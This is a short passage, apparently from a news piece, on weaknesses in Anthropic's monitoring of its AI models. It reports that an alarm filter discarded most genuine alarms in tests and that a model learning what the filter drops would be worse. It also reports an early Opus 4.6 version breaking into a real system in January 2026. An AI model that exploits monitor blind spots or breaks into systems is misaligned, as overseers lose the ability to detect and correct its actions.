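Monitoring has also shown weaknesses in tests. Anthropic filters its monitors' alarms before people read them, which reduces false alarms about 185-fold. In two of the company's tests, the filter also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Mowshowitz thinks this would be tolerable if the filter discarded them at random, but much worse if a model could learn what the filter discards.

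The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company therefore wrote its February assessment of that model without knowing that a version of it had already broken into a real system.
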